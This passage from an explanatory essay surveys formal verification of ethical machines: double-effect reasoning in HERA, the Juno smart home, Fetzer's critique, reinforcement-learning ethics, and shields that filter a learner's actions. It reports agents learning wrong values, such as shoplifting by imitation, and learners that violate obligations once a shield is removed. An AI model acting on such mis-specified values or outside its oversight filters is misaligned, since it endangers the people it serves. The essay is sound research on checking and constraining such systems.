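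LogiKEy produces consistency proofs and derivations. The LogiKEy paper reports no other known attempt to automate, in a single framework, so many logics that can handle Chisholm's puzzle. It also notes that the operator E in ETHAN's ethical policies resembles an obligation operator, so the aircraft was already using a fragment of deontic logic, though only to rank plans. The aircraft work included a proof about a program. LogiKEy's theory is much richer, but no one has verified a program's conduct against it.

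### Means, side effects and the but-for test

Deontic logic alone doesn't determine what makes an act wrong. Many moral theories define wrongness partly in terms of causes, so a machine that applies them needs a description of what causes what. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presented a software library that checks such descriptions against several principles, including utilitarianism and the principle of double effect. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents".

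A causal model of this kind lists the possible actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. Each consequence has a mechanism, which is a formula for when it occurs. For example, the consequence "people can see" occurs if it is daytime or the lights are on. The model also gives each item a number for how good or bad it is. To apply the doctrine of double effect, the designer must also specify which consequences each action is intended to have.

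HERA decides whether one thing caused another using the but-for test from law, under which x caused y if both happened and y would not have happened but for x. The program checks this by intervention, setting x to false, removing the mechanism that would otherwise produce x, and recalculating everything else. If y is now false, x was a cause of y.

Dennis and Fisher set out the doctrine as five conditions. Suppose a house can sound a siren when there is a fire. The siren warns the residents, which is intended and worth 10, and also wakes the neighbours, which is worth −2. Sounding the siren is neither good nor bad in itself.

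| Condition | The siren |
|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | Worth 0 |
| No intended consequence is bad | The only one is the warning, worth 10 |
| At least one intended consequence is good | The warning |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | Passes the but-for test below |
| The consequences add up to more than zero | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Checking the fourth condition requires an intervention, which means recalculating the outcome as if the neighbours slept through the siren. The residents still hear it, so waking the neighbours was a side effect and did not cause the warning. The house may therefore sound the siren.

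Now suppose the siren is on the roof, where the residents can't hear it, but the neighbours hear it and telephone them. The total is still 8, so a utilitarian calculation gives the same result. But nobody would telephone if the neighbours slept on, so their broken sleep is a means to the warning, and the doctrine of double effect therefore forbids the siren.

The but-for test has a well-known weakness when an outcome has two sufficient causes. If either the siren or the telephone call would have woken the residents, removing the call does not change the outcome. Under the test, the neighbours' waking then does not count as a cause of the warning, so the doctrine permits the siren again, even though the neighbours still woke and telephoned.

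Translating the doctrine into formulas can also introduce mistakes. Dennis and Fisher's wording of the second condition requires each intended consequence to be worth zero or more, but their formula requires more than zero, so it forbids an action that aims at a neutral intermediate step. Their fourth formula is also stricter than its wording, because it rules out a bad consequence that causes a neutral one. Finding such mistakes is part of validation, so people have to compare the formulas with the doctrine themselves.

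In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord wrote the doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic that can express what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do. Researchers had already used versions of it to formalise akrasia (giving in to temptation against one's own moral principles) and the false-belief task, which tests whether someone understands that another person is mistaken. ShadowProver, a theorem prover for the calculus, then derived verdicts on trolley cases that psychologists had used with human subjects. Diverting the trolley satisfies the doctrine, but pushing a man into its path does not, because hitting him is what stops the trolley.

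These are again derivations about described scenarios, and they do not show whether people want a robot to follow the doctrine. The paper cites an experiment in which Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a human or a robot in the same kind of dilemma. People viewed the situation differently when the agent was a robot, so an accurate formalisation of a human doctrine may give the wrong verdict for a machine.

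### A theory inside a program, in a changing house

Values also change with circumstances. People need to see in the evening but not when they are asleep, so a single number for "people can see" can't be right for both. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* by placing HERA inside a BDI agent called Juno, which runs on the MCAPL tools.

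Juno starts from a default causal model and a list of context specifications. Each specification is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where the guard φ is a formula that is true in the context and f is a set of changes to make to the model. By default, being able to see is worth 10. The night specification reduces this to 0 and gives being awake a value of −1. The daytime specification changes no values and only adds the fact that people can see. In every reasoning cycle, Juno updates its beliefs and returns to the default model, which removes any changes made for an earlier context. It then applies the changes for each guard that is true, uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible, and carries out one of them.

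Two contexts, such as night and fire, can hold at once. Dennis and colleagues require that overlapping contexts never assign different values to the same item, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. They leave open what to do when contexts do conflict.

Two theories were tried in a simulated smart home. The utilitarian version permits an action only if no alternative has a higher total utility. The Kantian version uses Immanuel Kant's principle that one must not treat a person merely as a means. In HERA, an action uses someone as a means if affecting them is a step toward its goal, and this is acceptable only if one of the action's goals also benefits them.

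The two theories disagree about when a house should switch on a games console to quieten noisy children. If a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian house switches the console on and the Kantian house does not, because the children don't benefit from the parent's goal. If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, both houses switch it on, because the children benefit from the presents. Dennis and colleagues concede that one could argue with their assumptions about parenting, but the disagreement is easy to trace to one entry in a table of who benefits from what.

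The Kantian principle can only rule actions out. On a quiet evening it permits both turning on the lights and evacuating the house, and gives no reason to prefer the lights. The researchers therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions that the Kantian one allowed.

Unlike the hospital example, Juno comes with a proof of compliance. From the reasoning cycle itself it follows that HERA has judged every action that Juno carries out to be permissible, with one exception. When nothing is permissible, Juno does nothing, and this default needs no approval. A house that did nothing during a fire could satisfy the theorem. The researchers therefore used AJPF to check a further property,

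□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

where ◇ means "eventually" and D means that the agent has attempted the action. At every moment, if the house believes there is a fire, it goes on to attempt an evacuation. AJPF tried all combinations and sequences of contexts and proved the property for both the utilitarian and the Kantian house. The paper reports no such proof for double effect, the doctrine under which the house would not evacuate.

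In the talk slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis distinguishes between systems where a separate ethical component constrains the rest and "global" systems, where every decision counts as an ethical decision. ETHAN consulted its policy only in an emergency. Juno is closer to the global kind, since even a decision about a lamp goes through the moral theory. The theorem about permissibility therefore covers everything the agent does, but an error in the table of values can also affect any decision.

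### Obligations over time

More recent work combines deontic and temporal operators. For example, a rule for a research project might be □(collect → O consent), meaning that whenever the project collects a person's data, it must have that person's consent. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies this deontic temporal logic to a study that uses people's financial data to learn about their mental health. The rules come from the study's ethics review and data protection assessment, the research literature, and the EU AI Act, and the researchers compile them into constraints for verification. The ethics here is a list of requirements that an institution has already accepted, so it is much easier to validate than a moral theory.

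*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes how Priya and Rao used deontic temporal logic to evaluate two predictive systems that were not themselves written in logic. They formalised requirements of fairness and explainability and applied an automated theorem prover to the systems. One predicts whether applicants will get a loan. American courts have used the other, COMPAS, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Priya and Rao reported that both systems violated some of the fairness requirements.

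A theorem prover can't take a statistical predictor as input. Someone first has to use data to write formulas that describe how the predictor treats different groups, and the proof starts from those formulas. If they are accurate, the result is good evidence of unfairness, because one real violation refutes a universal rule. A finding of fairness would have been weaker evidence, since it would depend on the formulas having left nothing out.

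Ghosh and Smith applied model checking to an uncrewed aircraft. They built abstract models in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, wrote the ethical requirements in temporal logic, and checked the models against those requirements, according to Drechsler and Plump. Ghosh and Smith also allowed for changes in the surroundings and for several agents acting together, which the emergency-landing proofs did not cover. Their result concerns only whether the abstract models comply with the requirements.

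Deontic methods classify actions as permitted, forbidden or obligatory, and some researchers think these three categories are too few. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes turning each norm into a number that measures how well an action complies, which a machine's control software can use directly. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the patient's condition is severe" can be true to degree 0.9.

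Dyoub and Lisi's example is a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. Nine rules assign a risk of physical harm based on the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, each on a three-step scale, and three more match each level of risk to an action. Dyoub and Lisi turned these twelve rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions, and followed the tokens to look for structural faults. They found no missing links, contradictions, or circular or redundant rules.

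They then compared the rules with a reference model that they had discussed with medical experts, and found that the rules left out the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. When the immediate risk was low, the robot would accept the patient's refusal, whereas in the reference model it would try again later if the long-term consequences were moderate or serious. The original rules were consistent but would still have let a patient come to harm slowly.

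After adding the missing factor, Dyoub and Lisi tested the revised rules on two of the experts' cases. A conclusion's truth value is that of its least true condition, multiplied by the certainty of the rule. In the first case, the patient had a severe illness (0.9) and a bad mental condition (0.8), and the rule's certainty was 0.9, so "the risk is high" came out at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The experts required more than 0.7, so the rules passed. In the other case, "try again later" also had to exceed 0.7 but reached only 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi's own formula requires multiplying this by the final rule's certainty of 0.8, which lowers it to about 0.51. The rules fail this case with either figure, and they conclude that the model still contains errors.

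At the time of the paper, they had programmed only the part that estimates risk, so there was no complete decision-maker to check for compliance. Few projects in this literature build one, and those that do, such as Juno, verify an agent whose rules stay fixed unless a person edits them. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that verification before deployment is not enough for agents that learn. Such an agent can form new goals and plans from what it learns, and some properties are then difficult or impossible to check fully, even if engineers repeat the check each time it learns something. Costantini proposes that the agent pause at intervals, test its recent conduct against temporal rules and correct any violation. This check covers only the current run, and it sometimes detects a violation only after it has happened.

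## What did these proofs leave unproved?

Anyone who relies on a verified ethical agent must still trust the rules its programmers gave it, the beliefs its sensors supply and the list of actions it can choose from. In the smart home that would not evacuate at night, only the rules were wrong, even though they fit on half a page.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified model of the house. It has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation, and the house may do either, both or neither. Four mechanisms describe what leads to what:

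- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

In the model, people's safety has a value of 10 and the lights being on has a value of −1. Each action has one intended consequence, which is people leaving the house for the evacuation attempt and the lights being on for turning on the lights. During a fire at night, the choices turn out as follows.

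| The house | Lights on | People leave | People safe | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | no | no | no | 0 |
| turns on the lights | yes | no | no | −1 |
| attempts an evacuation | no | no | no | 0 |
| does both | yes | yes | yes | 9 |

The doctrine of double effect requires a total above zero, which only doing both achieves. But without the lights nobody could see, leave or be safe, so the lights count as a bad means to safety, and the doctrine forbids doing both as well. No permissible choice remains, so the house does nothing.

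Dennis and Fisher blame the rule about means, which they say they had not fully grasped. But the printed model also breaks the doctrine's two conditions on intended consequences. One intended consequence, the lights being on, has a negative value, and none has a positive value, because the model doesn't list safety as intended and assigns no value to people leaving.

Dennis and Fisher now favour a repair that would move the −1 from the lights to a further consequence, the use of electricity. The next table applies the conditions as worded to a house that does both things, with any value missing from the model set to zero.

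| Condition | Model as printed | With the cost moved |
|---|---|---|
| The actions themselves are not bad | passes | passes |
| No intended consequence is bad | fails | passes |
| Some intended consequence is good | fails | fails |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | fails | passes |
| The total is above zero | passes (9) | passes (9) |

The house might still not evacuate after this repair. Someone would at least have to list safety as an intended consequence or give a positive value to people leaving the house. Without such a change, the house as printed in the paper would not evacuate in daylight either, when it doesn't need the lights. The full program may contain values that the simplified version omits, which would explain why Dennis and Fisher don't mention these other failures.

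These further faults strengthen Dennis and Fisher's case against relying on stakeholders' approval. Specialists wrote the rules, studied the failure and published a diagnosis, yet the published rules still contain faults that it doesn't cover. A family that approved the same half page would be unlikely to find them.

More careful interviews with stakeholders might help, but Dennis and Fisher point out that designers can't always settle the values beforehand, because some systems may have to adapt to their users over time. They suggest that such a system could recheck its ethics against standard scenarios as it learns, and flag user preferences that seem contrary to ordinary ethics.

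### Checking the program and checking the rules

Dennis and Fisher sort the properties that they and their colleagues have proved into two kinds. The first kind establishes that a program implements its ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always picks the least unethical option according to that theory. The second establishes that the programmers chose the right rules, by showing that the program does the obviously correct thing in a particular scenario. The first kind roughly corresponds to verification and the second to validation.

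Suppose a programmer enters the uncrewed aircraft's four principles in reverse order, so that damaging property is the gravest violation and harming people the least grave. If there is no empty field, the aircraft will choose a field with people in it over an empty road. The proof that it always picks the least unethical plan still holds, because the plan is the least unethical one under the reversed ranking, but the check on the landing scenario fails.

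People can easily get a ranking backwards. Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry planned a basic ethical policy for self-driving cars, under which property damage always takes "precedence" over personal injury. The ministry presumably wanted cars to damage property rather than injure people, but a programmer could read the same wording as an instruction to protect property first.

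The smart home's evacuation check would have kept failing after an incomplete repair, even if the programmers thought they had fixed the problem. But this kind of check needs a scenario where people agree on the answer. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their consequence engine, the governor that simulates a robot's actions, depends on somebody having already chosen suitable priorities. It also ranks an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. They expect this to be too simple for robots in the home, where a resident's privacy can conflict with a duty to report something. A model checker can show that a robot follows a given ranking of privacy and reporting, but people have to supply the ranking.

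### Beliefs that may be false

The property that Dennis and her colleagues proved for other versions of the smart home applies only if the house believes there is a fire. If the smoke detector has failed, the house never forms that belief, so it satisfies the property even during a fire.

Researchers mostly avoided this problem in their experiments. In their 2018 review of ethical machines, Dennis and Fisher observed that the case studies either interpreted evidence very simply or used an oracle, a stand-in that gives the program its facts in the right form. The aircraft's planner was one such oracle.

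A machine can detect or simulate physical events such as fires and collisions, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish risks to a person's autonomy, or predict the privacy risks when information passes between relatives and health workers. They propose a separate module for each ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and an arbiter that chooses based on the modules' reports. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the modules' accuracy. This makes the proof manageable, but someone still has to check whether the privacy module recognises a breach of privacy.

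Designers can also fail to foresee what the sensors will pick up. In a 1985 paper on the limits of correctness in computers, Brian Cantwell Smith discussed a system that mistook the moon for a missile because its designers had not predicted a lunar reflection. A program can process such a signal exactly as specified and still raise a false alarm.

### One move ahead

The consequence engine simulates only the robot's next action. Dennis and colleagues concede that it therefore cannot detect when an action that is harmless now will leave the robot with only unethical choices later.

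This happened on their own five-by-five grid, where the robot first moved to the far corner, putting the hole between it and the second human. The engine still followed the intended priorities, because it never chose an action when another available action had a better predicted outcome for the humans.

An engine that looked further ahead might have stayed within reach of both humans, but it would have had far more to simulate. With up to 25 destinations for each move, there are up to 25³ (15,625) sequences of three moves, before counting the humans' actions. A real room has many more positions than the grid, and people in it can do more than walk towards a hole or stand still.

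The proofs also omit timing. The smart-home formula requires the house to "eventually" attempt an evacuation, so an attempt an hour after the alarm would satisfy it. Engineers can write a deadline into a specification, but to prove that a machine meets it, they also need to know how fast the machine computes. In their 2018 review, Dennis and Fisher noted that ethical reasoning must often be both complex and fast, and that most existing systems had made some compromise on speed.

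### Options and concepts fixed in advance

The smart home in the printed model cannot call the fire brigade, because its designers gave it only two actions. A model checker tries combinations of the actions and facts in the model, so it cannot detect that a useful action is missing.

Ethical considerations can be missing in the same way. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz programmed a small humanoid robot to choose among six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medication. According to Dennis and Fisher, it compared the actions on eight ethical features, including harm and respect for autonomy. A consideration outside these eight would not affect the robot's choice, however important it was.

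Sometimes a machine also needs to find something out before it can choose well. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a support robot in a smoker's home. Adults may smoke in their own homes, but the robot might need to confirm that the owner knows the risks before leaving them alone. A governor that only accepts or rejects proposed actions cannot initiate that check.

Charisi and colleagues connect these omissions with common sense, which programmers have to write into a symbolic system explicitly. They cite the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is obvious to a human, but a machine has no basis for choosing until someone supplies one.

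Adding common sense also slows reasoning, because it requires a more expressive formal language, in which it takes longer to work out what follows from a set of statements. Charisi and colleagues conclude that symbolic methods are best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the contexts of decisions. The proofs about ethical agents all come from such domains, so they are poor evidence that anyone could prove similar things about a machine that has to deal with whatever people bring to it.

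### What can a proof say about a physical machine?

Each of these omissions is specific to one model or set of rules. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more general objection that would apply even to a program with perfect rules.

Fetzer was arguing against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that programming is an exact science and that one can in principle discover all the consequences of running a program from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer replied that this confuses algorithms with running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A running program is part of a physical system of causes and effects, and people can know how such a system behaves only from experience, which never provides certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee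 of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

The article provoked many angry letters, but some critics engaged with the argument. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), describes a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who held that the difference between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it computes is too small to matter. They argued that denying any useful relation between the two would make physical science impossible too.

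Barwise agreed with Fetzer that the theorems concern a mathematical model, and he gave the name "Fallacy of Identification" to mistaking a model for the thing it represents. But he thought models of computers were better than most in applied mathematics, because people build computers and know how they work. Hoare was also more careful than he had been elsewhere in a passage quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, where he wrote that proofs about the program, compiler and hardware would allow predictions "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

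Barwise's answer works well for the computer inside a robot but much less well for the robot's surroundings. Nobody designed the people walking towards the hole, and the grid predicted that both people would avoid it three times as often as the physical robots playing them did. Fetzer's argument, though, applies to every program that runs on a physical machine. That includes both a verified ethical governor and a language model, so the argument can't be a reason to trust one more than the other.

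Fetzer later stated his position more modestly in a newsgroup post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990). He wrote that proofs provide "relative, inconclusive evidence" about performance and should be one method among several, and that testing becomes more important when lives are at stake.

Few defenders of verification would disagree. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that the objection succeeds only against someone who wants to abandon testing. He notes that engineers still test seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions are all verified. They test code that the proof takes for granted, configurations that it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what people intended.

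### What a conditional proof is still worth

Defenders of verification reply that a proof with conditions still excludes a class of errors that testing can miss. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. An experienced driver can judge from a short drive how an ordinary car will handle a steep hill, but no test drive would reveal this fault. He cites a study of compilers, which translate source code for a machine, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of the CompCert compiler. He says the evidence suggests that people don't discover bugs in verified code.

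A similar benefit applies to ethical agents. If a verified aircraft landed among people while a road was free, investigators would have good reason to examine the planner's reports or the ranking of principles before the code that compares plans. Because the rules are explicit, they could find the faulty entry, change it and repeat the check. Charisi and colleagues also note that when designers let a customer set a value, its function is clear, so the designers can verify that the setting will not violate more general principles.

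A proof also has to be about the right requirement. In reply to Fetzer's newsgroup post, the computer scientist Ralph Johnson mentioned a radiation machine that had killed several people. He believed it had emitted too much power, and he would have put a limit on power in the one subroutine that turned the machine on, so that the program could never request a fatal amount. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, the Therac-25, explained that it had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. A power limit high enough for normal filtered treatment would not have prevented this, even if the engineers had proved that the program never exceeded it. They would have needed to prove that the filter was in place whenever the beam required it.

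## Can ethical behaviour learned by reinforcement be verified?

The robots and aircraft described so far follow rules that people wrote and then checked. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. Its designers supply only the rewards, such as ten points for delivering a parcel and minus one point for each step on the way. If some of the rewards reflect right and wrong, the program may learn to behave ethically without containing any ethical rules.

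Researchers usually describe the learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. A policy here assigns each state an action, or probabilities for choosing among several (the aircraft's ethical policy was instead a ranking of principles). It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

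### Why let a machine learn its ethics?

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that reinforcement learning suits machine ethics better than written rules. They objected that Bringsjord and colleagues' hospital robots needed every ethical rule in advance, so the robots could not learn a new rule or act sensibly while unsure which rules were right. They treat the correct ethics as a hidden fact about the world, which a learner must infer from evidence such as people's answers and behaviour. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the learner sees clues to the state but not the state itself.

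They tried this on the "Cake or Death" problem, where the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that baking people a cake is ethical and a 50% chance that killing them is. Baking one cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, and killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong choice is worth 0. Before choosing, the agent may ask a companion which is ethical, without penalty.

| What the agent does | Value if baking is ethical | Value if killing is ethical | Expected value |
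|---|---|---|---|
| Bakes at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kills at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Asks, then acts on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The table shows that asking is the best action. In Stuart Armstrong's earlier model, the agent's goal shifted as its beliefs about ethics changed, so it could sometimes do better by avoiding evidence. Here the goal stays fixed and only the agent's estimate of it changes, which removes that incentive. But the table also shows that the agent would kill three people if it had nobody to ask or if its companion gave the wrong answer. The mathematics guarantees the best action only relative to the values and the companion that people provide.

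A second example involves a robot that must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route could destroy the robot, and the object could burn while the robot takes the long one. The robot doesn't know which of the two its owner values more, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that it should ask whenever there is a fire. The problem is small enough to check by hand, and their printed values don't quite support this conclusion. If the robot thinks both preferences are equally likely, taking the long route without asking is worth 5.7. Asking leads to 5.7 or 6.5, depending on the answer, which averages 6.1 and leaves at most 5.6 after the penalty. Asking is better only if the robot already thinks the owner is more than 62.5% likely to prefer the object.

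Larger problems are much harder. The researchers acknowledged that finding the best policy under partial observability is intractable even for a limited number of steps, and that no algorithm can do it in general for an unlimited number. They also knew of no algorithm that could give a compact, understandable explanation of a learner's reasoning.

### The verifiability objection

A reply came a year later in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), which criticised a proposal by Stuart Russell and others to use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches people and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. One problem is that people misbehave. In the paper's "ShopWorld" example, an agent can buy a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to it, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying gains the agent 30 and stealing gains it 60 minus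 the expected penalty, so stealing is the better choice if the shop catches fewer than about 30% of thieves. A program that infers its values by watching such agents will learn to shoplift.

Another of their arguments is mathematical and would apply even if everyone behaved perfectly. In essence, it concerns a robot that moves between two rooms through a corridor. If the robot enters the corridor from room A, it ought to go on to room B, and vice versa, so the right action in the corridor depends on where it has been. No reward that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state can capture this norm, because for any such reward some optimal policy always takes the same action in the corridor. A robot that always turns towards B is right at most once, since afterwards it keeps returning to the room it has just left. Choosing by the toss of a coin is right half the time,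 and no other odds do better.

Adding a record of which room the robot came from to the state fixes this. Arnold and colleagues accept this but point out that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't provide that record, and that a state sufficient for every conceivable norm would have to contain the robot's whole history. The robot would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from experience. They also argue that a learner might learn what to do without learning why, so it could not give reasons or accept a correction in conversation. They propose a hybrid that states norms explicitly in logic and lets the learner maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy them.

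Charisi and colleagues argue that a learned system may solve a problem most of the time but is hard to certify as meeting any particular requirement, and they think this probably makes such systems unsuitable for critical uses. Dennis and Fisher doubt that anyone can currently verify purely learned ethics. They compare the difficulty with that of verifying machine learning in general, where the results are probabilities that rest on strong assumptions.

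These writers share a worry, which one can call the verifiability objection, but it contains three separate claims:

- **Principle:** nobody could ever verify learned ethics.
- **Practice:** nobody does verify it, at least in systems large enough to be useful.
- **Deployment:** nobody should therefore rely on it.

Charisi and her co-authors make the claim about practice and, for critical systems, the claim about deployment. Dennis and Fisher write "currently", so their doubt is only about practice. The shuttle argument comes closest to a claim about principle, but it shows only that one kind of learner cannot follow certain norms, not that nobody can check what a learner does. The claim about deployment needs a further premise about how much harm an unverified system could do and what people would use instead. The claim about principle is the strongest and the easiest to test, because a single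 verified learner would refute it.

### Checking a drone's policy

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes a drone that carries biohazardous material across a small grid to a hospital in high wind. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips in one of the other directions. The drone gains 10 points for reaching the hospital and loses 1 on any other square, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route. That route runs past a children's playground, where an accident would be especially bad.

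The designers could subtract points for the playground, but they would then have to guess how many, and each further moral concern would make the balance more arbitrary. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead state the requirement in a probabilistic temporal logic:

P≥0.75[¬◇playground]

This means that the probability of never entering the playground is at least 0.75. Requiring certainty would be useless because the wind can always carry the drone off course. Even the most careful policy avoids the playground with a probability of only 0.998.

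Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply an obligation operator to this formula. The operator comes from Horty's logic of agents, which was also used for the hospital robots, but they tie it to reward. An agent ought to ensure something if every optimal policy ensures it. This is an unusual sense of "ought", since a drone whose reward favours flying over the playground would have no obligation to avoid it. The check therefore tests whether the reward the designers chose produces the obligation they wanted.

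Suppose the drone flies along the edge of the playground and gets past each square there safely with probability 0.875. With two such squares, the probability of a safe flight is 0.875², or about 0.766, and the obligation holds. With three, it is 0.875³, or about 0.670, and the obligation fails. In the full model, the wind can also push the drone back, so that it passes the same square several times. The checker therefore solves a system of equations that relates the probability at each square to the probabilities at its neighbours.

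The algorithm first computes the optimal policy by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves an estimate of how much reward each state leads to. It then deletes every action that this policy doesn't choose, so that chance alone determines what happens next. Finally, it passes the result to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, which checks whether the formula holds. If several policies tie for the best, the program picks one by a fixed rule and checks only that one. The logic requires checking all of them, and the researchers say they could extend the program to do so.

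The same method can show what the drone ought to do after something has gone wrong, the situation that caused trouble in Chisholm's puzzle. When the researchers put a high reward on a checkpoint, the drone was obliged to reach it on the next move with probability at least 0.7. They then placed the drone one square to the north, as if it had slipped towards the playground, and ran the checker from there. The checker confirmed that the drone was now obliged to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 and try again.

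For learners of this size, learned behaviour can in principle be verified. Once a policy assigns actions to a finite list of states, the check is the same whether a person wrote the policy or an algorithm found it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check a policy that they compute from the model, rather than one that a network learned by trial and error, but extending the check to a trained network would take little work. An engineer could run the network once in each state, record which action it picks, and give the resulting table to Storm, without needing to understand the network's parameters.

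The method also works on models much larger than the drone's. The researchers applied it to the cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Their model had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each and more than three million transitions. Each obligation with a reported time took 21 to 25 seconds to check on an old laptop processor. Checking whether any policy at all could ensure a property took 47 to 63 seconds, probably because the checker could discard fewer actions. Checking Bremner and colleagues' hand-written governor had taken days for a choice among three tasks. The tools differ too much for a close comparison, but a learned policy is clearly not always harder to check than a hand-written one.

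However, the cartpole formulas have no ethical content. They describe properties such as how likely the pole is to tilt far to one side. The large experiment shows that the checker is fast, but the ethical example is small, with only 16 squares from which the drone can still move.

### Repairing a policy that fails

In the drone's case, the optimal policy almost never avoids the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore adjust the policy without changing the reward function. For each of the four directions in each of the 16 squares, they calculate how much a slightly higher chance of choosing that direction would raise the probability of avoiding the playground. They then shift the policy accordingly and repeat. One version averages these shifts with shifts that raise the reward. Another alternates, increasing the probability of avoiding the playground when it is below 0.75 and the reward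 when it is above.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for reward | close to 0 | 142 |
| Repaired by averaging | close to 1 | just under 110 |
| Repaired by alternating | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

The alternating method earns more because it takes all the risk the designers allow. Suppose the drone in the earlier illustration can choose between the route with three dangerous squares and a long detour that never comes near the playground. If it takes the dangerous route with probability x, it avoids the playground with probability 0.670x + (1 − x). This stays above 0.75 as long as x is below about 0.757. The drone could therefore take the dangerous route on three flights out of four and still meet its obligation.

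The people who set the threshold have to decide whether that is acceptable. The paper uses 0.75 in its experiment and recommends basing the number on a risk analysis that reflects how much danger the people affected will accept. The alternating method produces policies that hover around the threshold, and some fall slightly short, so a designer would have to pick one that meets it and run the checker again.

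A further experiment had the same problem as the shuttle robot. The researchers considered letting the drone fly over the playground if it first visited a checkpoint where someone inspects the cargo. The best policy they found that included the checkpoint earned less than 40, compared with almost 120 for avoiding the playground. The drone's policy depends only on its present square, so it could not switch to the shorter route after the inspection. If the state had recorded whether the cargo had been inspected, visiting the checkpoint would have been the better choice. Arnold and his co-authors were right that the state must include whatever part of the past a norm refers to, but for a norm like this a single yes-or-no entry is enough.

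### Filtering what the learner does

A designer can also leave the learner's policy unverified and control its actions from outside. Before each step, a filter called a shield removes the actions that would violate a specification, and the learner chooses among the rest. Arkin's ethical governor worked on the same principle. Engineers build a shield from a model of the environment, for instance by finding every state from which disaster can no longer be avoided and blocking the actions that could lead there. The proof covers only the shield and the model, so the learner can be a neural network of any size, even an untrained one.

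A learner trained behind a shield can fail to meet its obligations once the shield is removed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 grids of 12 squares by 12, each with ten coins worth 5 points, and gave the learner an obligation to avoid all the coins with a probability above 0.75. Behind the shield, it never took an action that violated this obligation. But when it had learned from reward alone, its probability of meeting the obligation without the shield fell below 0.2 on average, because it had never experienced the forbidden choices and so had not learned to avoid them. They also tried repairing the policy during learning to make the shield unnecessary. The probability rose towards the threshold but, on average, levelled out below it, so such a learner needs a fresh check before its shield is removed.

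Neufeld and colleagues built a shield for norms, called the "normative supervisor". *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using deontic logic and a list of norms, written in advance by people, to exclude impermissible actions. Some researchers have trained learners on a vegan version of Pac-Man, where eating the ghosts counts as unethical. A supervisor would remove any move that ends in eating a ghost, and the learner would try to score as highly as possible with the remaining moves. Logicians can check the list of norms with the methods they already use for hand-written systems. But the learner then learns only to play well, and the ethics is as fixed as in those systems.

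Baum and his co-authors want the machine to learn the rules too, in a form that people can read. Their example is a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks onto an occupied square of the bridge, it pushes that person in. The robot's ethics consists of default rules, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them:

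- If somebody is on the bridge, wait.
- If somebody is drowning, rescue them.

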